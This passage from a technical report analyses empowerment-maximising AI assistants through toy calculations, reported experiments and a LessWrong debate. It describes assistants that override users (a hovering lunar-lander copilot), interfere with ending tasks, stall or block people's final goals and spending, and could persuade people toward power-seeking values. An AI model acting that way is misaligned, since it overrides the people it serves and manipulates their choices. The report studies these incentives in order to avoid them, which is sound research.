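The threshold is 1.39 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.26 at 0.99, so it no longer collapses as the assistant becomes more patient. Applying the same factor $D$ to empowerment gives a threshold of $1/E=0.43$ at any discount factor, with or without the 1,000 unrelated outcomes.

Most of this improvement comes from rescaling the weight. Multiplying the weight by $1-\gamma$ directly would have the same effect for the isolated block of marble, and a large enough $\beta$ still makes blocking the best choice. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its current task. They can check this because they set the task, but a designer can't when the assistant serves people whose goals are unknown.

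*Be Considerate* (2021) presents a variant of the original formula that rewards the assistant for future tasks only at terminal states. Under this variant, an assistant that obstructs the sculptor forever never reaches a terminal state and gets no reward, so helping is best at any $\beta$. The assistant would even gain from hurrying her to any ending, including one that reduces the block to rubble. If the assistant can end the episode itself while the block is uncut, the threshold of 1.39 applies again, because that terminal state leaves all the block's options intact.

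The way endings are modeled can even reverse an assistant's preference. Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective adds up a penalty for lack of power at each step and stops at a terminal state. With their parameters set to 1 and goals that don't lose value with delay, the penalty for a single person with $b$ bits is $2^{-b}$. Helping the sculptor adds a penalty of 0.2 before the cut and 0.9 for the finished horse, or 1.1 in all. Blocking only the horse adds 0.25 at every step, or 2.5 over a very long game, so the assistant helps. If the finished horse is instead modeled as an absorbing state in which time goes on, its penalty recurs forever. The total penalty for helping is then 9.2, and the assistant blocks, even though nothing about the sculptor or the statue has changed.

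### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Correcting for endings changes how much reward the assistant loses by finishing a task, but the assistant still gains by preventing an ending that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They tested it with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it, while the agent has a separate task. When rewarded for being able to do future tasks, the agent went out of its way to take the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi can't be used in later tasks.

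Krakovna and colleagues fix this by adding a baseline policy, usually doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable if it had followed the baseline from the start. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network still interfered 0.05 times per episode on average, compared with 0.64 without the baseline. They also prove that in a deterministic world no policy earns more of the corrected auxiliary reward than the baseline.

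For the sculptor, this removes the assistant's reason to block but not its reason to stall. Suppose she needs exactly ten steps alone and one with help. She would have finished by the tenth step anyway, so the assistant earns no credit for the lion or the owl by keeping the block uncut after that. Blocking is now worse than doing nothing at every $\beta$. But helping ends her options nine steps earlier than the baseline would, so the assistant still loses credit for those nine steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing beats helping once $\beta$ is above 1.33.

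It is also unclear how to give empowerment itself a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any fall in empowerment below a baseline and found that this misses some side effects, because empowerment depends on how many states are reachable, not on which ones. An agent that swapped the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase could leave empowerment unchanged, so it would get no penalty when the vase broke.

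## What trained empowerment assistants did when a task had to end

According to the earlier calculations, an assistant will obstruct a person's last step if empowerment carries too much weight in its reward. Few experiments have tested this with a trained assistant. In most experiments, finishing a task either doesn't reduce the person's options or leads straight to another task. The main exception is the moon-lander experiment by Du and colleagues, which was also the first test with people.

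### Hovering in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a computer game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The game ends when the craft lands, crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time, and the last three count as failures. Most people find the game very difficult, so Du and colleagues gave each player a copilot that could replace the player's commands with its own. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags.

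Du and colleagues trained two copilots. Both earned a reward for landing in the right place, and one of them also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment, using the rough stand-in described earlier. They first tried both with simulated pilots, each with a different weakness. The percentages of successful landings were:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
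|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its previous action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control over the craft higher too, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Several comments suggested that the craft was steadier but that the players had less command of the side thrusters.

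So a small amount of empowerment helped people finish. One would expect this for most of the flight, because a slow, steady craft can reach more places and is also easier to land. Both copilots already earned a reward for landing, so the result doesn't show that empowerment alone would land the craft.

The bonus had a weight of 0.001, which had worked best with the simulated pilots in a search from 0.00001 to 10. Du and colleagues found that higher weights made the copilot focus more on stabilising the craft, and that when the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover. This is blocking, and it occurred at high weights, as the threshold in the previous section predicts.

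The hovering is very weak evidence, though. Du and colleagues mention it twice, in a sentence or two each time. They don't give a landing rate for it or the weight at which it begins, and they don't say whether the pilot was a person or a simulation. The user study's figures of 33% and 17% don't help, because both come from copilots that were not set up to hover. Those figures also don't separate crashes from flights that ran out of time, so the failures could include some milder hovering. The experiment can't check the value of the threshold either, because the stand-in measures the variance of the craft's final positions, not bits.

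### A badly set weight or a fault in the objective

The hovering could be a tuning problem. The copilot helped at one weight and got in the way at another, and almost any machine-learning system fails at some setting. The game is also very short and ends at landing, so hovering keeps options open only for the little time left. On this view, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land, because a real lander crashes when its fuel runs out, while a crew that lands safely may have years of work ahead.

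The opposing view is that the objective itself is flawed. Du and colleagues could find a good weight because they knew that the pilots wanted to land and could count the landings, which a designer can't do when the goals are unknown. Looking further ahead also has a drawback, since an assistant with a very long horizon may object whenever a person spends money or time that could have been saved (a later section covers that dispute).

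The fuel argument can be checked with some original arithmetic. Suppose the player has 4 bits of empowerment at every step in the air, the fuel lasts 100 steps, and a crash leaves 0 bits for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sums of empowerment are:

| Bits per step after a safe landing | Land now | Hover until the fuel runs out, then crash | Hover, then land on the last of the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
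| 5 | 500 | 254 | 437 |
| 3 | 300 | 254 | 363 |
| 0 | 0 | 254 | 254 |

If the crew can do more on the ground than in the air, landing at once is best, and an assistant that hovers is short-sighted. If they can do slightly less on the ground, landing at once is still better than flying until the crash, but the best plan is to hover for as long as possible and land at the last moment. In that case, limited fuel makes the assistant delay the landing instead of blocking it entirely.

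The bottom row describes a landing after which nothing else happens. Landing now scores zero, and hovering scores the same whether it ends in a landing or a crash. No discount factor changes this, because even a more patient assistant has no later options to take into account. The tuning explanation therefore holds for a lander with a mission ahead of it but not for a final goal. The game as programmed belongs in the bottom row. In the successful flights, the reason to touch down came from a separate landing reward, which required the designers to know the goal.

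### Freeing a trapped person

The other experiment by Du and colleagues had a much better result, but it doesn't test the same thing. A simulated person in a grid heads for a goal square and can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move them but doesn't know which square is the goal. In one set-up four blocks surround the person in the centre of the grid, and in the other two blocks trap them in a corner. A run fails if the person hasn't arrived after 1,000 steps. Over 100 trials with random goals, the success rates and average numbers of steps were:

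| Assistant | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 2.57 | 100%, 4.35 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55%, 3.3 | 92%, 4.51 |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 50%, 2.27 | 90%, 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 4.8 | 100%, 5.24 |
| Maximises the rough stand-in | 100%, 6.71 | 99%, 8.79 |

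The averages leave out failed runs, which is why the assistant that considered every square looks so fast in the centre. Goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true one. When the list lacked the true goal or was too long, goal inference failed in about half of the runs that started in the centre, usually because the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The empowerment assistant never failed in this way, but it took nearly twice as long as correct inference when the person started in the centre.

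The extra steps seem to have come from the assistant opening paths in every direction, including ones the person didn't need. They don't look like stalling, since the assistant had no information about the goal and couldn't tell which step would be the last. The stand-in's occasional failures also seem accidental. Du and colleagues attribute them to an inaccurate measure, which could sometimes lead the assistant to block the goal.

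Reaching the goal in this grid doesn't lower the person's score, because the assistant treats the goal as another square the person can enter and leave. A perfect success rate therefore shows that an empowerment assistant is good at freeing someone who is stuck, which the measure should reward, but it can't show what the assistant would do if reaching the goal kept the person from moving anywhere else.

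### Tasks that start again

Myers and colleagues moved to a harder setting, the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and prepare as many dishes as they can. The assistant carried ingredients and dishes, and the cook was a program trained to imitate human players. Delivering a dish empties a pot for the next dish, so finishing does not permanently reduce the cook's options.

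Their neural networks learned to predict the future of the kitchen with and without knowledge of the cook's latest action, and the assistant earned more reward the more that knowledge improved the prediction. Myers and colleagues compared it with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, one that used the older method of Du and colleagues, and one that acted at random. The average scores in three kitchens were:

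| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. In the Cramped Room, where ingredients have to pass through a narrow corridor, the older method scored 93% less than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues describe this as a problem of scale. They don't report what the older assistant did in the corridor, so it may have blocked the cook or simply failed to help. The older method also scored below random in their larger versions of the grid with blocks, which suggests that the problem was a poor estimate of empowerment more than a conflict between empowerment and finishing dishes.

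One episode in the Coordination Ring comes closer to the conflict. One of the two pots was nearly full and the other was empty. The assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in the empty pot, then added another onion to it. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was maximising the effect of the cook's actions, so it followed the cook's lead instead of filling the nearly full pot. An assistant rewarded for finished dishes might well have filled that pot first. This is a single example, and the pair still scored higher than any other pair in that kitchen despite the delay to one dish.

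Goals also reappear in the grids that Yang and colleagues built for a user and a bystander, but there the bystander's tasks could go unfinished. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but the user's goals never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander never helped the user. The assistant therefore left the box there, with the same result for the bystander as if it had blocked them.

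An assistant that infers goals is not automatically safer for the people around it. When Yang and colleagues allowed assistants to freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the goal-inferring assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 96% of layouts. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, while the other assistant calculated the user's options assuming that the bystander would move randomly, so it had already allowed for the disturbance.

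### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues extended empowerment to language models by training assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. A common problem with such assistants is that the programmer accepts a long block of suggested code, then spends time repairing the part the assistant guessed wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

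Their training method works on finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and asks how much of what follows was predictable. If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code up to that point, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability that a language model gives to the next $i$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the method chooses the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

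The assistant then learns to produce that continuation and stop. A higher threshold $\eta$ allows longer, less certain completions. At $\eta=0.32$, the chosen text continues while its total probability stays above 80%, and at $\eta=4$, while it stays above about 6%. Typing predictable text gives the programmer little effective empowerment. If the assistant types it instead, the programmer's next action is more likely to matter.

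Ellis and colleagues first tested this with a simulated programmer on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant and $\eta=0.32$, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative training method or untrained version. The trained assistant also scored higher (0.150 against 0.057) on a measure that discounts correct solutions by how much text the programmer had to read and write.

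Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the trained assistant, now with $\eta=4$, which people in a pilot study had preferred. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
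|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People preferred the trained assistant, even though it did less. These figures work out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with the trained assistant and 21 with the other, so its advantage was that it wasted less of their time, not that it supplied more code. Relevance ratings for the suggestions did not differ significantly.

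Neither experiment was set up to detect an assistant holding back a program that was nearly done, and no such case was reported. Ellis and colleagues don't say how many of the eighteen people solved their problem. The simulated programmer could write at most 10 tokens per round for 50 rounds, so a long program depended on accepted suggestions, and an assistant that suggested very little could have left it incomplete. The published scores count incomplete programs and finished but wrong ones alike as failures. More than 80% of the problems went unsolved even with the trained assistant, and the scores don't show how many of those ran out of rounds.

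Two features of the design give reason not to expect hovering here. First, only the programmer can declare the program finished. The assistant can make a bad suggestion or none at all, but it can't override a command as the lander's copilot could. Second, the assistant earns nothing from an unfinished program, because training doesn't reward later states or sum empowerment over time, which is what gave the sculptor's assistant an incentive to block.

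The rule even reverses what that assistant would do. If the sculptor is certain to carve the horse, her next cut is predictable, and an assistant trained this way would make it for her. This removes the incentive to obstruct, but the assistant may finish too soon, because it judges what is likely from the work so far and doesn't check what she has decided. In a code editor, the programmer can fix such a mistake with a few keystrokes, since they have to accept each suggestion and can delete it afterwards. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically. If one of those guessed wrong about an irreversible step, the user couldn't undo it.

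## Goals that add options and goals that use them up

In most of these experiments, reaching a goal left the person with about as many options as before, but reaching many real goals changes that number. People want an instrumental goal, such as a nursing qualification, for what it makes possible afterwards. They want a consummatory goal, such as a good meal, for its own sake, and reaching it may leave them with fewer options.

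| Goal | What it opens | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing qualification | Every job that requires it | Fees and years of study |
| Ladder | Repairs above head height | Its price |
| Savings | Anything money can buy | Purchases the saver went without |
| Restaurant meal | Almost nothing | Its price |
| Gift to a stranger | Almost nothing for the giver | Its price |
| Retirement | Free days | A salary, and a career that is hard to re-enter |
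| House | A place to host, rebuild or borrow against | Savings, and the ease of moving away |
| Marriage | Plans that take two people | Other partners, and decisions made alone |

The qualification, the ladder and the savings are mostly instrumental, while the meal, the gift and retirement are mostly consummatory. People usually want a house or a marriage both for itself and for what it leads to, and each opens some options and closes others.

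An empowerment reward depends on the options a goal adds and uses up, not on why the person wants it. Learning the piano purely for pleasure is a consummatory goal, but it leaves the person able to do more, so the assistant has a reason to help. In general, though, the reward should make the assistant more willing to help with earning and training than with spending and settling down. It might help a woman build up a pension for thirty years, then stall when she wants to retire on it.

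### A wallet with ten coins

Suppose a person has 10 coins, and the only outcome that counts is how many she has spent by the end. She can spend anywhere from 0 to 10, which gives 11 possible outcomes, or $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits. If she buys dinner for 6 coins, her final total can only be from 6 to 10. That leaves 5 outcomes, or $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, a loss of 1.14 bits. (This example is original, as before.) The loss is the same whether she loves the dinner, hates it, or loses the 6 coins without buying anything.

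It does depend on how much she had to begin with:

| Coins before a 6-coin dinner | Bits before | Bits after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 2.32 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 6.57 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 9.96 | 0.01 |

So the assistant has most reason to resist spending when the person is poor. This is partly prudent, since the person may need the last few coins in an emergency. But greater wealth weakens the reason to resist only for small purchases. Giving away half of what one owns reduces empowerment by about 1 bit, whether one starts with 100 coins or a million.

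The loss also depends on whether she can earn the money back. In the table below, she either never recovers the coins or earns back one per step until she has 10 again. Each figure is the discounted sum of her lost empowerment, starting just after dinner.

| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins never replaced | 11.4 bits | 114 bits |
| One coin earned per step | 3.06 bits | 3.50 bits |

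If the assistant also earns a reward of 1 for the dinner, helping is worthwhile as long as the weight on each bit is below 1 divided by the total loss in bits. As the assistant becomes more patient, that limit falls from 0.088 to 0.0088 for coins she never replaces, but only from 0.33 to 0.29 for coins she earns back. A patient assistant is therefore a problem mainly when the money spent can't be replaced, as with a retired person's spending.

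The bias towards instrumental goals can reverse when the horizon is longer. Suppose the 6 coins buy a ladder that she can't return, and that lets her make one of two repairs, or neither. If an outcome is defined by the coins spent and the repair made, she has $5 \times 3 = 15$ possible outcomes after buying the ladder, or 3.91 bits. If the horizon is too short to include both buying the ladder and using it, she had only 11 outcomes beforehand, so she gains 0.45 bits by buying it. With a longer horizon, the repairs already count before she buys the ladder, so she starts with 21 outcomes, or 4.39 bits, and loses 0.49 bits by buying it.

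The same holds for any step in a deterministic world. A nurse could already do everything her qualification allows before she had it, because she could get the qualification first. If an assistant measures her options over a horizon that covers everything she could ever do, the qualification will therefore never count as a gain, and the fees can only count as a loss. An assistant has a reason to help her train if its horizon is shorter, if it gives later outcomes less weight, or if she might fail without help.

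### Cannell's argument and the objection about spending

The fullest dispute about goals that use up options took place on the web forum LessWrong, under Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). The essay rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as knowledge, health, money and influence. If that is true of people, Cannell argues, a safe AI system does not need a detailed model of human values, because it can give people the means and let them choose their own ends. He adds that the values that depart most from empowerment are also the most likely to change as people change, so an AI system that locked in today's version of them could do great harm.

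Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that an AI system that aims only to make him powerful would oppose his using that power, because using it depletes it. He compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, which may collect in a nearby pond or join a river to the sea. So many rivers lead to the sea that water there no longer shows any trace of where it started. Similarly, people whom an assistant had gradually persuaded to want power for its own sake would end up with the same values, whatever they had cared about before.

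Steven Byrnes agreed that such a system would aim for him to accumulate resources rather than spend them, and to prefer doing so. He asked how the formula could distinguish two cases. Both raise the person's later empowerment, but only the first helps the person. In the first, the system spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over on Tuesday for the person to use for the rest of their life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, and from Tuesday the person gathers the resources themselves.

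Cannell answered that a system more capable than people would find it more effective to create wealth itself than to turn a person into a better earner. This doesn't address spending. A person who no longer wants to buy dinner keeps more coins, whoever earned them. If the system makes her rich, buying dinner lowers its objective by almost zero bits, so it has little to gain from changing her. But if she wants to give away half her fortune, doing so lowers the objective by about 1 bit at every later step, and the system could avoid that loss by talking her out of it.

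Cannell also pointed out that the system has to preserve the person's identity, or it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner replied that this makes identity a constraint on the search rather than part of its goal, so the system would still remove every practical difference between the person and a pure power-seeker that its definition of that person allowed. Cannell partly agreed, writing that without safeguards for identity, such a system would favor constant sacrifice by people for the long term.

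### Whether long-run values and empowerment converge

His main defence was that the conflict is only between the short term and the long term. For any reasonable final values, he claimed, the path that maximises empowerment is also the best long-term path. In the thread he gave this a rough mathematical form:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tV(w_t)\Big)$$

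Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is the person's own values, $P$ is their power, and $f$ is a planner that returns the best course of action for a given sum. The claim is that the two courses of action are nearly the same for a patient enough planner.

The sculptor is a counterexample. Let $V$ be 1 at every step when the horse exists and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be her empowerment in bits. The best plan for $V$ is to carve the horse at once, but the best plan for $P$ is never to carve anything. This is true at every discount factor $\gamma$ above zero, so the plans don't converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

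Saving fits the claim much better. Suppose the 10 coins grow by 5% at each step, and the owner's enjoyment is proportional to the amount she spends. Waiting one more step multiplies the value of spending by $1.05\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is her discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, this product is less than 1, so she should spend at once, and an assistant that favors saving hinders her. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is about 1.04, so she should save. If she has 100 steps to live, her best plan is to save until the last one and then spend everything, and until that last step her plan and the assistant's are the same.

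If she had no last step, she would always do better by waiting longer, so she would never spend anything and her patience would gain her nothing. The agreement therefore holds on the way to the goal but not at the moment of reaching it, and it is most complete for someone who never reaches it. Cannell acknowledges that death limits how patient a person can sensibly be, though he expects later technology to remove the limit. An assistant that knew when she would die would have no reason to stop her spending on the last step, or to help her do it, because she will have no options afterwards in any case.

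He conceded in the thread that the convergence fails for some values, and gave the example of someone who wants to die. He thought the assistant's refusal in that case was a point in its favour. He reasoned that the wish comes from suffering and most people would rather be rid of the suffering, so a system that fully shared human values would also refuse. Another commenter answered that several countries permit euthanasia. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't extend to carving a horse or having a child, because those wishes don't usually come from something the person would rather be rid of.

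Cannell describes one experiment that supports his view that some obstruction comes from short-sightedness. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained an assistant to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach in a grid. A large reward that the assistant did not know about lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. With a short planning horizon, the assistant stood in the leader's way, since the tunnel offered few moves. With a longer one, it stepped aside. But if the leader can walk back out of the tunnel, going in limits its options only temporarily, and a longer horizon takes into account the states it can reach afterwards. Looking further ahead would not have the same effect if the tunnel closed behind the leader.

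### Spending as conversion

A third commenter brought up tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. Both deliberately give up options because they want to commit to something. Cannell replied that most such spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He conceded that some spending doesn't do this, such as buying an expensive meal and eating it alone at home.

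In the wallet example, a 6-coin dinner cuts the number of outcomes from 11 to 5, so conversion increases her options only if what the dinner brings multiplies the remaining outcomes by more than 2.2. If dinner with a colleague lets her later get one of two favours, or neither, that multiplies them by three, for a net gain of 0.45 bits, just as with the ladder on a short horizon. One possible favour would only double them, which isn't enough. So Cannell may well be right about many dinners, and one could check by counting the outcomes with and without each dinner.

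The trouble with ranking dinners by the options they add is that a useful colleague scores higher than an old friend who can't do anything for her, and a last visit to a dying parent uses up options without adding any. Steiner made a similar point about music. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had proposed that the drive behind art is surprising compressibility (finding an unexpectedly short description of something). Steiner wrote that music is compressible, but a system that really optimised for surprising compressibility would not produce music. People start with the things they like and then notice that these score better than their opposites. Evenings with friends score better than loneliness, but that doesn't mean an empowerment maximiser would choose them.

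Byrnes finds the claim that fun and status derive from empowerment ambiguous. It could mean that people want empowerment and learn that fun is a way to get it, or that evolution gave people a direct liking for fun because their ancestors gained from it. He accepts the second reading and rejects the first, since children do things for fun long before they could know that it will make them more capable. If he is right, fun is a consummatory goal for the person having it, whatever its evolutionary history. In a follow-up, *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he treats money differently. He says he has no innate drive for money and likes having it because he has learned that it buys other things he likes, which makes it an instrumental goal for him.

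The follow-up also lists goals that evolution favoured even though they reduce empowerment, including sex, raising children and helping close relatives. Cannell had written that the exceptions are almost all to do with sex. Byrnes thinks this is an overstatement, given child-rearing. The couple at the start of this report face the same problem, and Cannell acknowledges that a system that empowers only certain people "may seek to end reproduction". He expects the problem to shrink if the system serves humanity as a whole. That is plausible, because the child's own options then count too, provided that the system counts people who don't exist yet. The same argument doesn't apply to goals such as a meal or a statue, because they don't create a new person whose options would count.

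### Tuning the discount factor and learning the rest

If the problem is that the assistant is more patient than the person, the designer could match its patience to theirs. Cannell suggested this, but warned that taking it too far would break the convergence his argument depends on. The commenter with the submarine example doubted that any setting would work. An assistant that doesn't look far enough ahead helps badly, and one that looks too far ahead always wants the person to hoard. A fixed cutoff produces odd behaviour near the cutoff, and nobody has said how a flexible one would work.

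The wallet example shows a more basic limit. When nothing replaces the coins, the dinner lowers the total score by $1.14/(1-\gamma)$ bits, which is 114 at a discount factor of 0.99, 11.4 at 0.9 and 2.28 at 0.5. The dinner is a net loss at every discount factor because it never adds anything to the score. Tuning the discount factor can weaken the assistant's resistance, but a reason to help has to come from another part of its reward.

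Cannell also suggests that the assistant learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment for the long term, which is why his essay's title contains the word "almost". He thinks this is a good tradeoff because short-term wants are much easier to model. Errors in modelling values grow with time, so a system that looks far ahead should be very unsure what people will want, and empowerment is a reasonable substitute for those unknown wants.

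This is the strongest of his replies, and it probably works for dinners. It also brings back goal inference, with the errors that empowerment was supposed to avoid, though only for wants that are easy to observe. But it sorts goals by how far off they are, not by whether people want them for themselves, so it doesn't cover consummatory goals that take decades. Retirement, a child and a large sculpture are all long-term, so the assistant would handle them with empowerment, even though they all end by using options up. The suggestion also misses people who want to give up power permanently. A fourth commenter mentioned someone who knows that power would corrupt them, and someone who would like to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error.

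This dispute rests on a disagreement about which values matter. Cannell thinks it is risky to build in the values that depart from empowerment, because they are the most likely to drift. Byrnes answers that those values decide whether the far future contains anything worth having. He argues that people may accept that their values will drift, but they care a great deal about how. Uncertainty about what a person will want in thirty years is a good reason to leave them room to choose then, but a much weaker reason to obstruct what they have decided on now. (A later section discusses how long it is rational to wait under such uncertainty.) Heitzig and Potham (2026) retain the more ambitious hope. Their working hypothesis is that a system with no beliefs about anyone's actual goals can be useful as well as safe, though they use a different measure from Cannell's.

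### A theorem that links empowerment to reward

Cannell referred to convergence theorems without stating one for assistants. Theorem 3.1 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is the closest thing there is, and Myers and colleagues believe it to be the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It is the inequality from the beginning of this report:

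$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

The average reward $\mathcal{J}$ lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the person chooses an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ is their reliability and $Q$ is the total reward they can expect after taking the action. If $\beta$ equals $e$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats (about 0.36 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If $\beta$ is ten times as large, the same empowerment guarantees only 0.05. So for a given level of empowerment, the guarantee is weakest for people who most reliably act on what they want.

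The inequality implies a certain level of reward when empowerment is high, but it doesn't imply that reward is low when empowerment is low. For example, a sculptor who has finished sculpting a horse can have everything she wanted with 0 bits of empowerment.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of the person's reward among the states of the world is equally likely. No state is then more likely to be wanted than any other, so rubble is as likely as a horse to be the sculptor's favourite. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would also work, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer would have to know something about what people want.

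It also needs ergodicity, which they define as the person and the assistant having some way to behave that gives every state a positive probability of being reached from the starting state. They add that a world that resets to a random state meets this condition automatically.

The proof has three steps. First, it lets $\gamma$ approach 1, so that the measure depends on the very distant future. In an ergodic world, the effects of any single action have faded by then, so the person's present action carries information about that future only because it is evidence of what they want, which shapes everything they do later. Second, the action therefore can't carry more information about the future than it carries about the person's wants. Third, people whose actions depend heavily on their wants must do better than people who act at random, and the size of this advantage gives the bound.

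### Where irreversible goals break the proof

The marble meets the ergodicity condition as written, because a sculptor who starts with the uncut block and chooses at random can end up with any of the five states. But the first step of the proof fails, because a cut permanently affects the future, whatever the sculptor wanted.

One can check that the inequality then fails. Take a sculptor whose $\beta$ is almost zero, so that at each step she leaves the block alone or makes one of the four cuts with nearly equal probability. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, each choice she makes while the block is uncut carries 1.6 bits about how it will end up. She is still choosing at the second step with probability 0.2, at the third with probability 0.04, and so on, which brings the sum to 2 bits. The right-hand side is close to zero, since $\beta$ is close to zero and $\mathcal{J}$ can't exceed 1. So her effective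 empowerment is high, although her actions have nothing to do with what she wants and she does no better than chance. (This check is original, not a result that Myers and colleagues report.)

The theorem therefore requires a stronger condition than the one it states, which is that people can always get from any state to any other. This holds for a sculptor who receives a new block after every statue and for a cook whose pot is empty again after each dish, but not for a couple who have a child. So the theorem gives no guarantee for the irreversible goals that an assistant and a person are most likely to disagree about.

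### An average over people who might have existed

Even in a world where nothing is irreversible, $\mathcal{J}$ can be high while its term for one reward is zero, because it is an average over all the rewards the person might have had.

Suppose a person might have any of 100 goals, all equally likely, and reaching the goal they have is worth 1. One assistant makes 99 of the goals certain and the last one impossible, for an average of 0.99. Another gives the person a 90% chance at every goal, for an average of 0.9. The first assistant has the higher average and is better for 99 people out of 100, but it is worthless to someone who wants the remaining goal. Even a high average does not rule out this kind of failure.

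Myers and colleagues mention that the possible rewards could stand for a population of users with different objectives. On that reading, it makes sense for a designer to care about the average, just as a city might judge a bus network by how many people it gets to work. But a good average guarantees nothing for the sculptor, whose goal isn't a random draw from the possible ones, since she has already said that she wants a horse.

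## Measuring attainable goals instead of reachable states

An average over many goals can hide one goal that the person has no chance of reaching. Heitzig and Potham score each goal the person might have separately and then combine the scores. They treat a goal as a set of states in which the person has what they want. The goal of having a horse contains one state, the finished horse, while the goal of having some animal contains the horse, the lion and the owl.

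The score for a single goal $g$ is the attainment capability:

$$C^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and not in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The expectation is over the next state, $s'$, assuming that the person pursues $g$ and the assistant follows its actual policy. A goal that the person is certain to reach in $d$ steps therefore has a capability of $\gamma_h^d$. The person's discount factor, $\gamma_h$, sets how much less a goal counts when it is reached later. The assistant has its own discount factor, $\gamma_r$, which sets how much weight it gives to the person's future power.

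To compute this, the assistant needs a model of how the person would act if they had each goal, but it doesn't need a belief about which goal they actually have. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of the formula from six axioms. The axioms allow more than one version, and they say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

### From capabilities to bits

Individual power combines the capabilities:

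$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C^{g}(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

If the person can choose any of $k$ goals and be certain of attaining it, individual power is $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$ matters when chance is involved. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the person's choice halves the number of possible outcomes. With $\zeta=2$, individual power is 1 bit for the certain outcomes but 0 bits for the tosses, since $4\times(1/2)^2=1$ and $\log_2 1=0$.

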